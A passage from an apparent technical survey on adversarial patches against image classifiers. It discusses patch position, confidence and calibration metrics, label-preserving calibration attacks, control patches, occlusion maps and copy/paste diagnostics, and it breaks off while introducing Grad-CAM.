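A PatchMap map applies to one pattern, so a position that withstands "Plate" might fail against a pattern made for that position. *TAPDreamer* reports that patches optimised separately for each of four corners reduced the robot's task success to 0% at all four. When the researchers moved the upper-left patch unchanged to the other three corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of trials, about as often as with random patterns. A map made with the upper-left patch alone would therefore have shown only one weak corner, although all four were equally weak.

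*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) optimised a pattern for each position and found similar success rates across the image on DeiT, a vision transformer, even for photographs with the object in the centre. *Patch-Fool* (2022) moved patterns made for the centre of an image to other positions on the same image. They worked fairly well nearby and poorly far away. Universal patches, including those in PatchMap, should be less sensitive to position if they were optimised over many positions.

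Making a new pattern for every position would remove the dependence on one pattern, but it would take far too long. At the 19 seconds per patch reported for *IAP*, covering the PatchMap grid would take about 66 hours per image. Methods that optimise both position and pattern therefore try only some of the combinations.

The simplest approach is to choose the position first. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, slides a plain grey square over the image, picks the most sensitive position, and then optimises a pattern there. It gives competing methods the same position, so that differences in success come from the patterns. However, the best position for a grey square may not be the best one for the finished pattern. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) make this criticism of an earlier grey-square method.

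Rao and colleagues instead moved the patch during the search. After each change to the pattern, they tested shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the shift that increased the classifier's error most. If no shift increased the error, they left the patch where it was. This requires five forward runs of the network per round instead of one. On the traffic-sign classifier, the error rate was 98.8%, compared with 95.4% for random positions. Most of the gain over the fixed corner therefore came from using different positions, rather than from moving the patch during the search.

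Li and Ji trained a network that takes an image and outputs both a pattern and a position for the patch. Pixel positions are whole numbers and have no gradient, so the method blends neighbouring pixels to allow fractional positions during training. On ImageNet, with patches covering 1% of the image, untargeted attacks succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for Karmon and colleagues' method, which doesn't search for a position. At 10% of the image, both methods succeeded almost every time. Choosing the position seems to matter most for small patches, although Li and Ji ran the competing method for only 50 rounds, while Karmon and colleagues had allowed up to 10,000.

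A black-box attack has to find a position for the patch using only the model's outputs. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this with reinforcement learning. Their program tries a position and settings for the pattern, measures how the model's scores change, and adjusts its next attempt. In tests on face recognition, the method succeeded 65.6% of the time, averaged over three models and two kinds of attack. Two methods that changed only the pattern reached 42.1% and 46.8%, and one that changed only the position of a ready-made sticker reached 39.0%.

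## Measuring the change in confidence

Testing a patch produces two lists of scores, one for the clean image and one for the patched image. Reducing them to a single number requires several choices, which can determine whether the patch looks harmful.

Take an imaginary classifier with three classes, dog, wolf and cat, and two photographs of dogs. A patch changes their scores as follows:

| | Clean scores (dog, wolf, cat) | Patched scores | Confidence in "dog" | Label |
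|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (5, 3, 0) | (4, 4.2, 0) | 0.876 → 0.446 | dog → wolf |
| Image 2 | (12, 6, 0) | (9, 6, 0) | 0.998 → 0.952 | dog → dog |

### Which class to follow

The tester can track confidence in the originally predicted class, the true class, or the attack's target class. For the first two, the tester measures the drop in confidence, and for a target class t, the rise, conf(t, x′) − conf(t, x).

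On image 1, confidence in "dog" drops by 0.43 and confidence in "wolf" rises by 0.43. Confidence in "cat" rises by only 0.002, so a tester targeting "cat" would record a failure even though the label changed.

Suppose image 1 shows a wolf, so the classifier was wrong before the patch was added. Confidence in the predicted class still drops by 0.43, but confidence in the true class rises by 0.43 (a drop of −0.43) because the patch happened to correct the mistake. The predicted class is therefore suited to testing stability and the true class to testing damage.

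Papers often report the confidence of the top-ranked label, even when a patch changes which label that is. In the photographs by Brown and colleagues, this number rose from 97% to 99% when the patch was added, but the 97% was for "banana" and the 99% was for "toaster", so the difference doesn't measure the change in confidence for either label.

In their preprint on PatchMap, Kimhi and colleagues do not make clear whether they recorded confidence in the true class or in the predicted label. One figure caption describes confidence in the true class at every position, but the description of the data files mentions the predicted label and its "corresponding" confidence. If the files contain only the confidence in the predicted label, readers cannot use them to calculate the drop in true-class confidence at positions where that label is wrong.

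### Drops, ratios and margins

An absolute drop can't exceed the confidence that the class had at the start. If a classifier gives "dog" 0.3 and every other class less, no patch can produce a drop above 0.3, even if it changes the label. Ranking pictures by absolute drop can therefore make uncertain predictions look stable. Dividing by the starting value removes this limit:

relative drop = [conf(y, x) − conf(y, x′)] / conf(y, x)

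This gives 49% for image 1 and 4.5% for image 2. Its weakness is that it treats a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

The margin, a class's lead in score over its strongest rival, avoids probabilities altogether. The effect of the patch is then

margin loss = margin(y, x) − margin(y, x′)

On image 1, the patch lowers the margin of "dog" by 2.2, from 2 to −0.2. On image 2, it lowers the margin by 3, from 6 to 3. The margin falls more on image 2, but confidence falls only about a tenth as much as on image 1.

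The softmax causes this mismatch because it saturates, or flattens out, near 0 and 1. If the score of a class with confidence p changes slightly, the confidence changes by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.11 for clean image 1 and 0.0025 for clean image 2. Lowering the "dog" score on image 2 from 12 to 9 reduces the confidence by 0.045, but lowering it by another 3 would reduce it by 0.45. A small drop from a very high confidence can therefore mean that half the margin has been lost.

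The margin is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores every class except the strongest rival. Suppose a class leads its strongest rival by 5 and all other scores are far lower, so its confidence is 0.993. If a patch raised the scores of 998 other classes to that rival's level, confidence would fall to 0.13 but the margin would still be 5, so a tester who reported only margins would miss the drop.

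Someone who sees only the probabilities can still calculate the margin by taking the natural log of the ratio of two confidences. For clean image 1, the margin is ln(0.876/0.119) = 2.0. This doesn't work when a system rounds its output to 1.00 and 0.00.

### Scores on different scales

Halving all the scores in the example changes no label, since the order of the classes stays the same. But on image 1 the drop in "dog" shrinks from 0.43 to 0.24. Halving the scores is the same as setting a parameter of the softmax called the temperature to 2. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the general formula, which for class k is

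conf(k, x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

As T approaches 0, the leading class takes all the confidence. As T grows without limit, every class approaches the same share. The two drops depend on the temperature in different ways:

| Temperature | Drop on image 1 | Drop on image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

At a temperature of 4, confidence drops more for the picture that keeps its label. Two networks could therefore agree on the label of every image, patched or clean, and still produce different drops, and even rank the images differently by size of drop. A larger average drop on one network is evidence that its predictions are less stable only if the tester has first checked how the two networks scale their scores.

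Temperature scaling is a common way to adjust that scale. The engineer keeps the network fixed and chooses the single value of T that best fits the network's confidences to a set of labelled images, usually by maximising the average log confidence in the true class. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that the best T is typically above 1 because neural networks are commonly overconfident.

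Fitting T separately for each network before comparing their drops in confidence makes the comparison fairer but not exact, because a T fitted to clean images may be a poor fit for patched ones.

Another solution is to divide the margin loss by the clean margin, which gives a ratio that does not depend on scale. The ratio is 110% for image 1 and 50% for image 2 at every temperature, and the label changes whenever it exceeds 100%. However, it becomes very large when the clean margin is close to zero.

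*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposes a loss for attacks that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Without the minus sign in the paper's formula, this ratio falls from 6/12 to 3/9 for image 2. The ratio also depends on the third-highest score, so if a patch raised only "cat" on image 2, from 0 to 3, the ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 even though the lead of "dog" over "wolf" stayed the same.

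Some systems are designed to distort the confidence they report. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defense that multiplies the scores by a random factor before the softmax, which preserves the label but misleads attackers who rely on confidence. If the factor were 1 for one query and 0.5 for the next, the confidence in "dog" for image 1 would fall by 0.19, from 0.876 to 0.690, without any patch. Anyone testing such a system has to average the confidence over many queries or record only labels.

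### One number from many trials

With n trials, which may be different images, positions or patches, and drops d₁ to dₙ, the usual summaries are

mean drop = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n

worst drop = the largest dᵢ

share over a limit = (number of trials with dᵢ > τ) / n

Suppose one classifier's confidence drops by 0.05 in each of ten trials, and another's drops by 0.5 in one trial and not at all in the other nine. The mean drop is 0.05 for both, but the second classifier's worst drop is ten times larger. The share of trials with a drop over 0.1 is zero for the first classifier and 10% for the second. If the limit is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the share is zero for both, so a tester who picks the limit after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. Plotting the share against every possible limit avoids this.

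The mean drop in confidence can hide changes that cancel out. If a patch lowers confidence by 0.3 on half the images and raises it by 0.3 on the rest, the mean drop is zero. Averaging the absolute changes would give 0.3 and show the instability.

When a test covers several images and patch positions, the order of the calculation affects the result. For example, a patch might lower confidence by 0.6 at the first position and 0 at the second on one image, and by 0 and 0.6 on another. Averaging over the images first gives a mean drop of 0.3 at each position, so the worst-position figure is 0.3. Taking the worst position for each image and then averaging gives 0.6. The lower figure applies to an attacker who must use the same position on every image. The higher one, which corresponds to PatchMap's worst-location drop, applies to an attacker who can choose a position for each image.

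### Calibration over many images

None of these measures shows whether an initial confidence of 0.9 was justified. That depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many predictions.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, set out the two standard measures. For the expected calibration error, the tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the share of correct predictions in each bin with the average confidence:

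ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. The Brier score skips the bins. In its simplest form, it compares the confidence in each predicted label with cᵢ, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − confidenceᵢ)²

The full version adds up the squared errors over all classes. Lower is better for both measures.

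A classifier can have a low calibration error even if its confidences are uninformative. If a classifier with 76% accuracy gave every prediction a confidence of 0.76, its calibration error would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Its simple Brier score would be 0.18, compared with 0 for a classifier that gave a confidence of 1 to every correct prediction and 0 to every wrong one. But the Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones, so a change in the score doesn't show which of the two changed.

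The calibration error also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore repeats its comparisons using several versions of the error, as well as the Brier score and the log likelihood.

Good calibration over many images doesn't show that the confidence of any one prediction is right. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 photographs a confidence of 0.8. It labels all 50 sharp photographs correctly, but only 30 of the 50 blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its calibration looks perfect, even though 0.8 is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones.

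If a patch lowers the confidence of one prediction from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of a correct answer does not necessarily fall by 20 percentage points. To estimate that chance at 0.7, the tester would need to test many images with the same kind of patch and count how many predictions at that confidence were correct. Kimhi and colleagues list changes in calibration error and Brier score among the measures for PatchMap, but their analysis covers only success rates and confidence drops.

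### Attacks that keep the label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that changes confidence but not the label. It computes how each pixel value affects confidence in the predicted label, then moves every value one small step to lower that confidence if the label is correct or to raise it if the label is wrong. If the step would change the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

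The attack was tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the black-box version, the gradients came from ten separate ResNet-50 networks. With steps of at most 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the full Brier score of the attacked ResNet-50 rose from 0.336 to 0.656, while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. For EfficientNet-B0, which has a different architecture, the score rose from 0.322 to 0.585.

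ResNet-50 was probably an easier target because the ten stand-in networks shared its architecture. With steps a hundred times smaller, its Brier score still rose to 0.474, while EfficientNet-B0's reached only 0.342.

In the white-box version, the attack nearly reversed the confidence ranking of EfficientNet-B0's predictions. Almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. The attack needs each image's true label to choose whether to raise or lower the model's confidence, and a real attacker may not have the labels that a tester has.

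*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares four attacks of this kind. Each one searches in small steps and keeps a step only if it moves confidence in the intended direction and leaves the predicted label unchanged. The table shows the black-box results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | Calibration error | Average confidence |
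|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Raise all confidences | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Lower all confidences | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Move each confidence towards a random value | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Lower it for correct labels, raise it for wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |

Raising confidences does little damage here because the network was already confident and usually right. Lowering them also takes fewer queries. Starting from predictions near 90%, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by about 10 percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount.

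The softmax explains part of this difference. The average confidence fell to 78% in one direction and rose to 99% in the other. Measured by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which behaves much like a margin, the upward move was about 2.6 times as large as the downward one. Changes in confidence of the same size can therefore require different amounts of effort from an attacker.

An attack on this network could raise the calibration error to at most 0.99. To reach that, every wrong prediction would need a confidence of 1 and every correct one a confidence of 1/100, the lowest possible for the top label among 100 classes. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.606 and 0.99 to the limited number of search steps.

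The attack's stopping rule must also affect the measured change in confidence. The attack lowers confidence by shrinking the gap between the two most likely classes, and it stops when this gap is below 0.01. If two classes hold nearly all the confidence, it stops when each has about 0.5. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the objective. Its own attack, on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, instead pushes the confidences of all classes towards equal values.

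Changing a classifier's confidence can make its calibration better or worse. Emde and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 and leaving the predicted labels unchanged. Lowering confidence in the true class raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. On a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, raising confidence in every predicted label cut the error from 9.0% to 0.9%, presumably because that network had been underconfident. Someone monitoring only accuracy and calibration error would have seen the effect of this second attack as an improvement.

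Recent work has extended these attacks to other systems. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks that change how uncertain a Bayesian network appears about handwritten digits. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates images that a classifier still labels correctly but with little confidence, and uses them as training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that a model's owner can deliberately train it to report low confidence on chosen kinds of input while keeping the correct label, without altering any image.

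Good calibration doesn't seem to protect against such attacks. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested language models that state their confidence in words or numbers, and a method that improved their calibration did not make them less vulnerable.

The image attacks described so far may alter pixels anywhere in the image. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tests attacks that are closer to a patch because they change only a band at the top or bottom. They raised the calibration error of a detector of AI-generated images from 0.167 to 0.237 with the top band and to 0.251 with the bottom band. But they also changed the detector's predicted labels, so the increase reflects both new mistakes and shifts in confidence.

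Attacks meant only to change the predicted label can also raise a model's confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that on most of 16 datasets, the image-text model CLIP was more certain about attacked images than clean ones, even though it misclassified them more often.

A label-preserving attack would be simple to adapt to patches. The tester would alter only the pixels under the mask and, like Obadinma and colleagues, reject any step that changes the label. The result would show how far a patch can move confidence without being noticed by someone who checks only the labels.

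### Limits on how bad calibration can get

Since a better attack might do more damage, Emde and colleagues try to bound the worst case. They start from classifiers that average their output over many noisy copies of an image. For such a classifier, existing methods can guarantee, with high probability, that the label stays the same and that confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, as long as the total change to the image is small. The largest possible Brier score then follows directly, because the worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

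worst Brier score = (1/N) [ Σ over correct (1 − lᵢ)² + Σ over wrong uᵢ² ]

For one correct prediction with limits of 0.6 and 0.9 and one wrong prediction with limits of 0.3 and 0.7, the worst score is (0.16 + 0.49)/2, or 0.325.

The calibration error is harder to bound because a changed confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination. If they miss it, the result is too low, so it is an estimate of the worst case and not a proven limit.

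*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) computes a bound on the calibration gap in each confidence bin without using noisy copies. The bound is the sum of the gap on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and the largest change in confidence predicted from the gradients at those images. On eight sets of medical images, the measured gap stayed within this bound in 90% to 99% of bins for three transformer networks.

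The bound is loose despite that success rate. For the two smaller transformers, it differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. It is also not guaranteed to hold, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and an allowance for sampling error doesn't cover correct labels that an attack deliberately changes. On three datasets whose test images differ from the training images, the share of bins within the bound fell as low as 23% for a ResNet-18.

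Neither method covers patches, because both limit the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Fillioux and colleagues set this limit at 0.1, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single value by more than 0.1 exceeds it.

### Miscalibration that imitates robustness

Extreme confidence can mask a model's gradients and inflate its measured accuracy under attack. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with text classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The standard model classified 89.0% of clean reviews correctly, but only 17.8% after an attack that swaps words. They then divided its scores by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence to 99.98% without changing any predicted label. Accuracy under the same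 attack rose to 54.4%.

The extra 36.5 points can't be real robustness, because the two versions give the same label to every possible text, so any review that fools one also fools the other. The attack used changes in confidence to choose which words to swap, and with confidence near 100%, swapping a word hardly changed it. When the researchers fitted a sensible temperature, ran the attack on the rescaled model and tried the resulting reviews on the overconfident one, accuracy returned to 17.8%. Some training methods unintentionally made models look more robust in the same way.

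Image classifiers had shown the effect years earlier, in a defence called defensive distillation. Engineers train a network at a high temperature T and then use it at a temperature of 1, which makes its scores about T times larger. With T at 100, scores like those of image 1 would become (500, 300, 0). The confidence in "wolf" would then be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) divided the scores by T before attacking, which removed the apparent protection.

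Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, report a result that looks similar. They trained a ResNet-50 at a temperature of 100 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it at a temperature of 1. Its accuracy under a standard gradient attack was 94.3%, compared with 0% for a network trained at a temperature of 1. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, its accuracy was only 37.3%. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't resist targeted attacks, and their analysis finds that its gradients are weak. They don't report dividing the scores by 100 before the attack, which would show how much of the 94.3% reflects real robustness.

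High-temperature training may still have some benefit. Raina and colleagues trained a text classifier at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated it before the word-swapping attack. Its accuracy under the attack was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained at the normal temperature. This gain is much smaller than the one that disappeared after recalibration. A similar check for patches on a very confident image classifier is to divide its scores by a fitted temperature, repeat the patch search, and try the new patches on the original network.

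## Finding out why the confidence changed

A patch may lower a classifier's confidence by hiding part of the object or by adding features of another class. The classifier may also react to any sharp-edged square, because few of its training photographs contained one. The drop in confidence alone does not show which cause is responsible, but a tester can separate them by pasting other squares of the same size in the same place, each with only some of the patch's properties.

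### Control patches

| Control square | What it has in common with the patch | What it means if the patch does more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | Hides the same pixels, has a sharp edge | The pattern matters |
| Random noise | The same, plus a busy texture | A busy texture is not enough |
| Ordinary picture of the target class | The same, plus features of that class | Resemblance to the target is not enough |
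| Shuffled patch | The same, plus the patch's exact colours | The arrangement of the colours matters |

Shuffling a patch's individual pixels turns it into something close to noise, while shuffling larger blocks keeps the texture inside each block. If the block-shuffled patch still changes the confidence, the classifier is probably responding to local texture rather than overall shape.

All four controls hide the same pixels and have a sharp edge, so they can't separate the effect of hiding from the effect of the edge. To separate them, the tester can blur the border of the grey square, or move the square to a part of the background that the classifier doesn't use. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) similarly blurred the borders of patches they pasted into training images, so that the network would not simply learn to react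 to sharp edges.

In studies with such controls, the optimised pattern usually causes most of the harm. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020), a patch lowered an object detector's average confidence by 0.692, while random noise of the same size lowered it by less than 0.010. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* compared optimised squares with squares that had ordinary defects, such as blur or noise, at the highest severity. Defects in 32 of an image's 196 squares changed a ResNet-50's correct label on 3.7% of images, while one optimised square changed it on 30.6%. The comparison slightly favours the optimised square, because a blurred square still shows some of the original image.

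Adding an ordinary picture of the target class to an image also does little to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted such pictures into images of other classes. Average confidence in the target class was 0.0024 for whole pictures and 0.0018 for crops from their centres, compared with an average of 0.001 per class when there are 1,000 classes. The toaster picture that Brown and colleagues used as a control was also much less effective than their optimised patches.

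However, a plain square can itself affect the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50's answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because the black squares resembled a grid. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new labels had little to do with the original one. A single small square should have a weaker effect, but its appearance may still account for some of the drop in confidence.

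Vision transformers allow a cleaner control because they process the image as a set of squares, so the tester can leave out the squares under the patch instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer tested this way often gave the same label even when large parts of the image were missing. A convolutional network needs a complete image, so the tester has to paint over the patch. Training the network on partly blacked-out images reduces the resulting bias, but the tester is then studying a different network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the network's scores without retraining it, which reduced the bias in its experiments.

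Grey squares can also understate how much an ordinary object in the same place would affect the classifier. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) covered parts of car photographs with the same kind of mask, filled either with plain grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than grey did, although neither was optimised against the classifier. Maps of the network's attention stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey masks but often moved to the covering material under textured ones. A tester who compares an optimised patch only with grey might therefore attribute to the optimisation a loss of accuracy that ordinary vegetation or rubble would also cause.

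### Subtracting the control

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "banana" and "toaster", and a tester tries a grey square and a patch on the same photograph:

| Image | Margin of "banana" | Confidence in "banana" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.98 | |
| Grey square on the fruit | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Patch on the fruit | −1 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Patch on the background | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

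The patch lowers the confidence by 0.71, and a grey square covering the same pixels lowers it by 0.10. Painting the patch grey would therefore raise the confidence by 0.71 − 0.10 = 0.61.

Hiding the fruit lowers the confidence by 0.10, and adding the pattern lowers it by a further 0.61. On the background, where the patch hides nothing useful, the same pattern lowers the confidence by only 0.25. The pattern lowers the margin by 3 in both places, and hiding the fruit lowers it by 2, so the patterned patch on the fruit lowers it by 5. The pattern reduces confidence more when the fruit is already hidden because softmax saturates, so the same drop in margin changes the confidence less when the margin starts out large.

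Using margins fixes this example, but the effects of covering separate regions don't always add up in margins either. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from its head or its body. The margin is 4 if either is visible and 0 if neither is, so covering one alone changes nothing, but covering both removes the whole margin. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the general limitation that covering one region measures its effect only while everything else is visible. A Shapley value averages a region's effect over all combinations of the other regions. Here it would give the head and the body 2 points of margin each, but the number of combinations to average over doubles with every extra region.

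If the grey square lowers the score through its own appearance, subtracting the drop it causes understates the pattern's effect. Repeating the subtraction with several fills, such as grey, black and a blurred copy of the hidden pixels, would show how much the result depends on the fill.

### Occlusion sensitivity

Sliding the plain control square across the whole image is a separate test, called occlusion sensitivity. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to check whether a classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square over each image and recorded the confidence in the correct class at every position. A region's importance is the drop in confidence when the square covers it.

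When a grey square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, confidence in "pomeranian" fell sharply and the predicted label became "tennis ball". The square contained no ball, so a wrong class can gain confidence just because the evidence for another class is hidden. In a patch test, a rise in confidence in "toaster" therefore doesn't by itself prove that the patch has features the classifier associates with toasters.

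Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how strongly one of the network's internal feature maps responded. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to the text on the car, but the predicted class depended most on the wheel. So strong activity inside a network is a poor guide to what its prediction depends on.

The size of the square affects the map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that a large square can hide several features at once, while a small one gives noisy results. It also notes that filling the square with a flat colour creates textures that don't exist in real tissue, and suggests blurring the region or filling it with plausible content instead. Other versions of the test use random pixels, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes, or average the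 result over many plausible fills, which requires a second model to predict what the hidden region might have contained.

An occlusion map and a vulnerability map such as PatchMap have the same form, except that one uses a plain square and the other an optimised pattern. Subtracting them position by position would show where the pattern matters and where any square would do. Kimhi and colleagues report no plain-square control, so their figures can't separate the two. (Some defences also slide masks over an image, but to prove that no patch could change its label.)

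### Pasting in natural objects

While occlusion removes part of the image, a copy/paste test adds something, usually a picture of an ordinary object, to find out whether the classifier associates that object with another class. If the label changes, people can often describe the cause in words, which is rarely possible with an optimised pattern.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues optimised patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies, using an image generator so that the patches would contain recognisable shapes. The patches contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph, which changed the prediction from "bee" at 55% confidence to "fly" at 97%. Their other examples are the six images out of 50 on which confidence in the target class rose most, so they show that such changes are possible, but not that they are typical.

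*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter and colleagues, found such associations in the network InceptionV1. The researchers ran a million training images through it and recorded one layer's activity at a random position in each image. They grouped similar records and generated a picture for each group, showing roughly what the network responds to. Comparing the groups that support two similar classes let them guess which objects, when added to an image, would change the network's prediction from one class to the other.

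One group that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same internal feature for the stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the label became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball", which is arguably correct.

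Another comparison suggested that the network treats noodles as evidence for "wok" over "frying pan". OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan picture fooled the network 45% of the time, while other pasted objects fooled it up to 93% of the time. The explanation is probably different from the one for the baseball. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training pictures showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, so the network learned a real correlation that has nothing to do with the shape of the pan.

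For each comparison, the researchers tested ten pasted pictures on 1,000 training images of the original class. The pictures produced the target label on about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared each picture with a patch of random noise to check that it was not merely blocking the evidence for the original class.

### Automating the search

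Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the human guesswork. Their method, SNAFUE, looks for pictures that turn one class (the source) into another (the target):

1. Generate ten artificial patches that make the network mistake source images for the target.
2. Record the network's internal response to each patch, and to each of 265,457 natural pictures.
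3. Keep the 300 natural pictures with the most similar responses, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten most likely labels.
4. Paste these at random places into 50 images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The researchers ran the search on a ResNet-18 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, pairing each with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 pictures selected, 3,451 (6.9%) gave the target label in at least half of the trials. The success rate subtracts the share of images that already had the target label without a patch. As a control, the researchers used crops from the centres of target-class pictures, screened in the same proportion, and reported a success rate of 10.4%. If the two percentages measure the same thing, unrelated-looking pictures worked about two-thirds as often as pieces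 of the target object.

Only 963 of the 5,000 class pairs had a picture that reached a 50% success rate, so all 3,451 successful pictures must belong to those pairs, an average of three or four out of ten per pair.

The test also favours success in several ways. The pasted pictures were 100 pixels wide in images of 256 by 256, so they covered 15% of the area. The target was always a class that the network already confused with the source, so hiding a distinguishing detail might be enough to change the prediction to the target. Subtracting the unpatched rate doesn't correct for this, and the paper reports no control using grey or noise patches. Each class has only 50 validation images, so the final success rates probably come from the same images that the method used to select the pictures.

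The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the classifier label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, and only one of 1,000 selected pictures worked at least half the time.

Some of the associations are easy to understand. Pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, presumably because cats often sit in boxes. Pictures of young children changed its label from "bicycle-built-for-two" to "tricycle". Others are ambiguous. The pictures that made the network mistake one breed of brown dog for another showed brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

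### One prediction or a whole class

If pasting a picture of a cat onto a photograph of an envelope changes the label to "carton", the prediction is unstable under that picture at that position, but the cat may not be the reason. To check, a tester would have to separately paste several other cats, several pictures of similar colour without cats, and a grey square onto the same photograph. If only the cats change the label, the classifier's association between cats and cartons explains why this prediction failed.

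A high success rate over many envelopes is better evidence that the classifier associates cats with cartons, but the picture may still fail on a particular envelope. In the SNAFUE tests between similar classes, at least one of the ten selected pictures worked on at least one of the 50 images for all but one of the 5,000 pairs. With so many attempts per pair, this may only mean that most classes include a few borderline images.

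A successful paste also doesn't show that the classifier used the association on the clean image. Pasting noodles onto a frying pan can change the prediction to "wok", but a picture labelled "wok" may contain no noodles, or the network may have recognised the pan by its shape. To find out whether one "wok" prediction depends on noodles, the tester has to run an occlusion test, covering the noodles in that picture.

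### Using patches to test heat maps

Heat maps offer a quicker explanation than a set of controls, since many need only one forward and one backward pass through the network. But for an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the classifier used, so it is hard to tell whether a map is right. A patch makes the map easier to check, because if the label changes when only the pixels inside the patch differ, the cause must be in the patch.

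Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used this idea to test Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the network's feature maps A₁, A₂, … from a late layer and gives each a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. The heat at position (i, j) is

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

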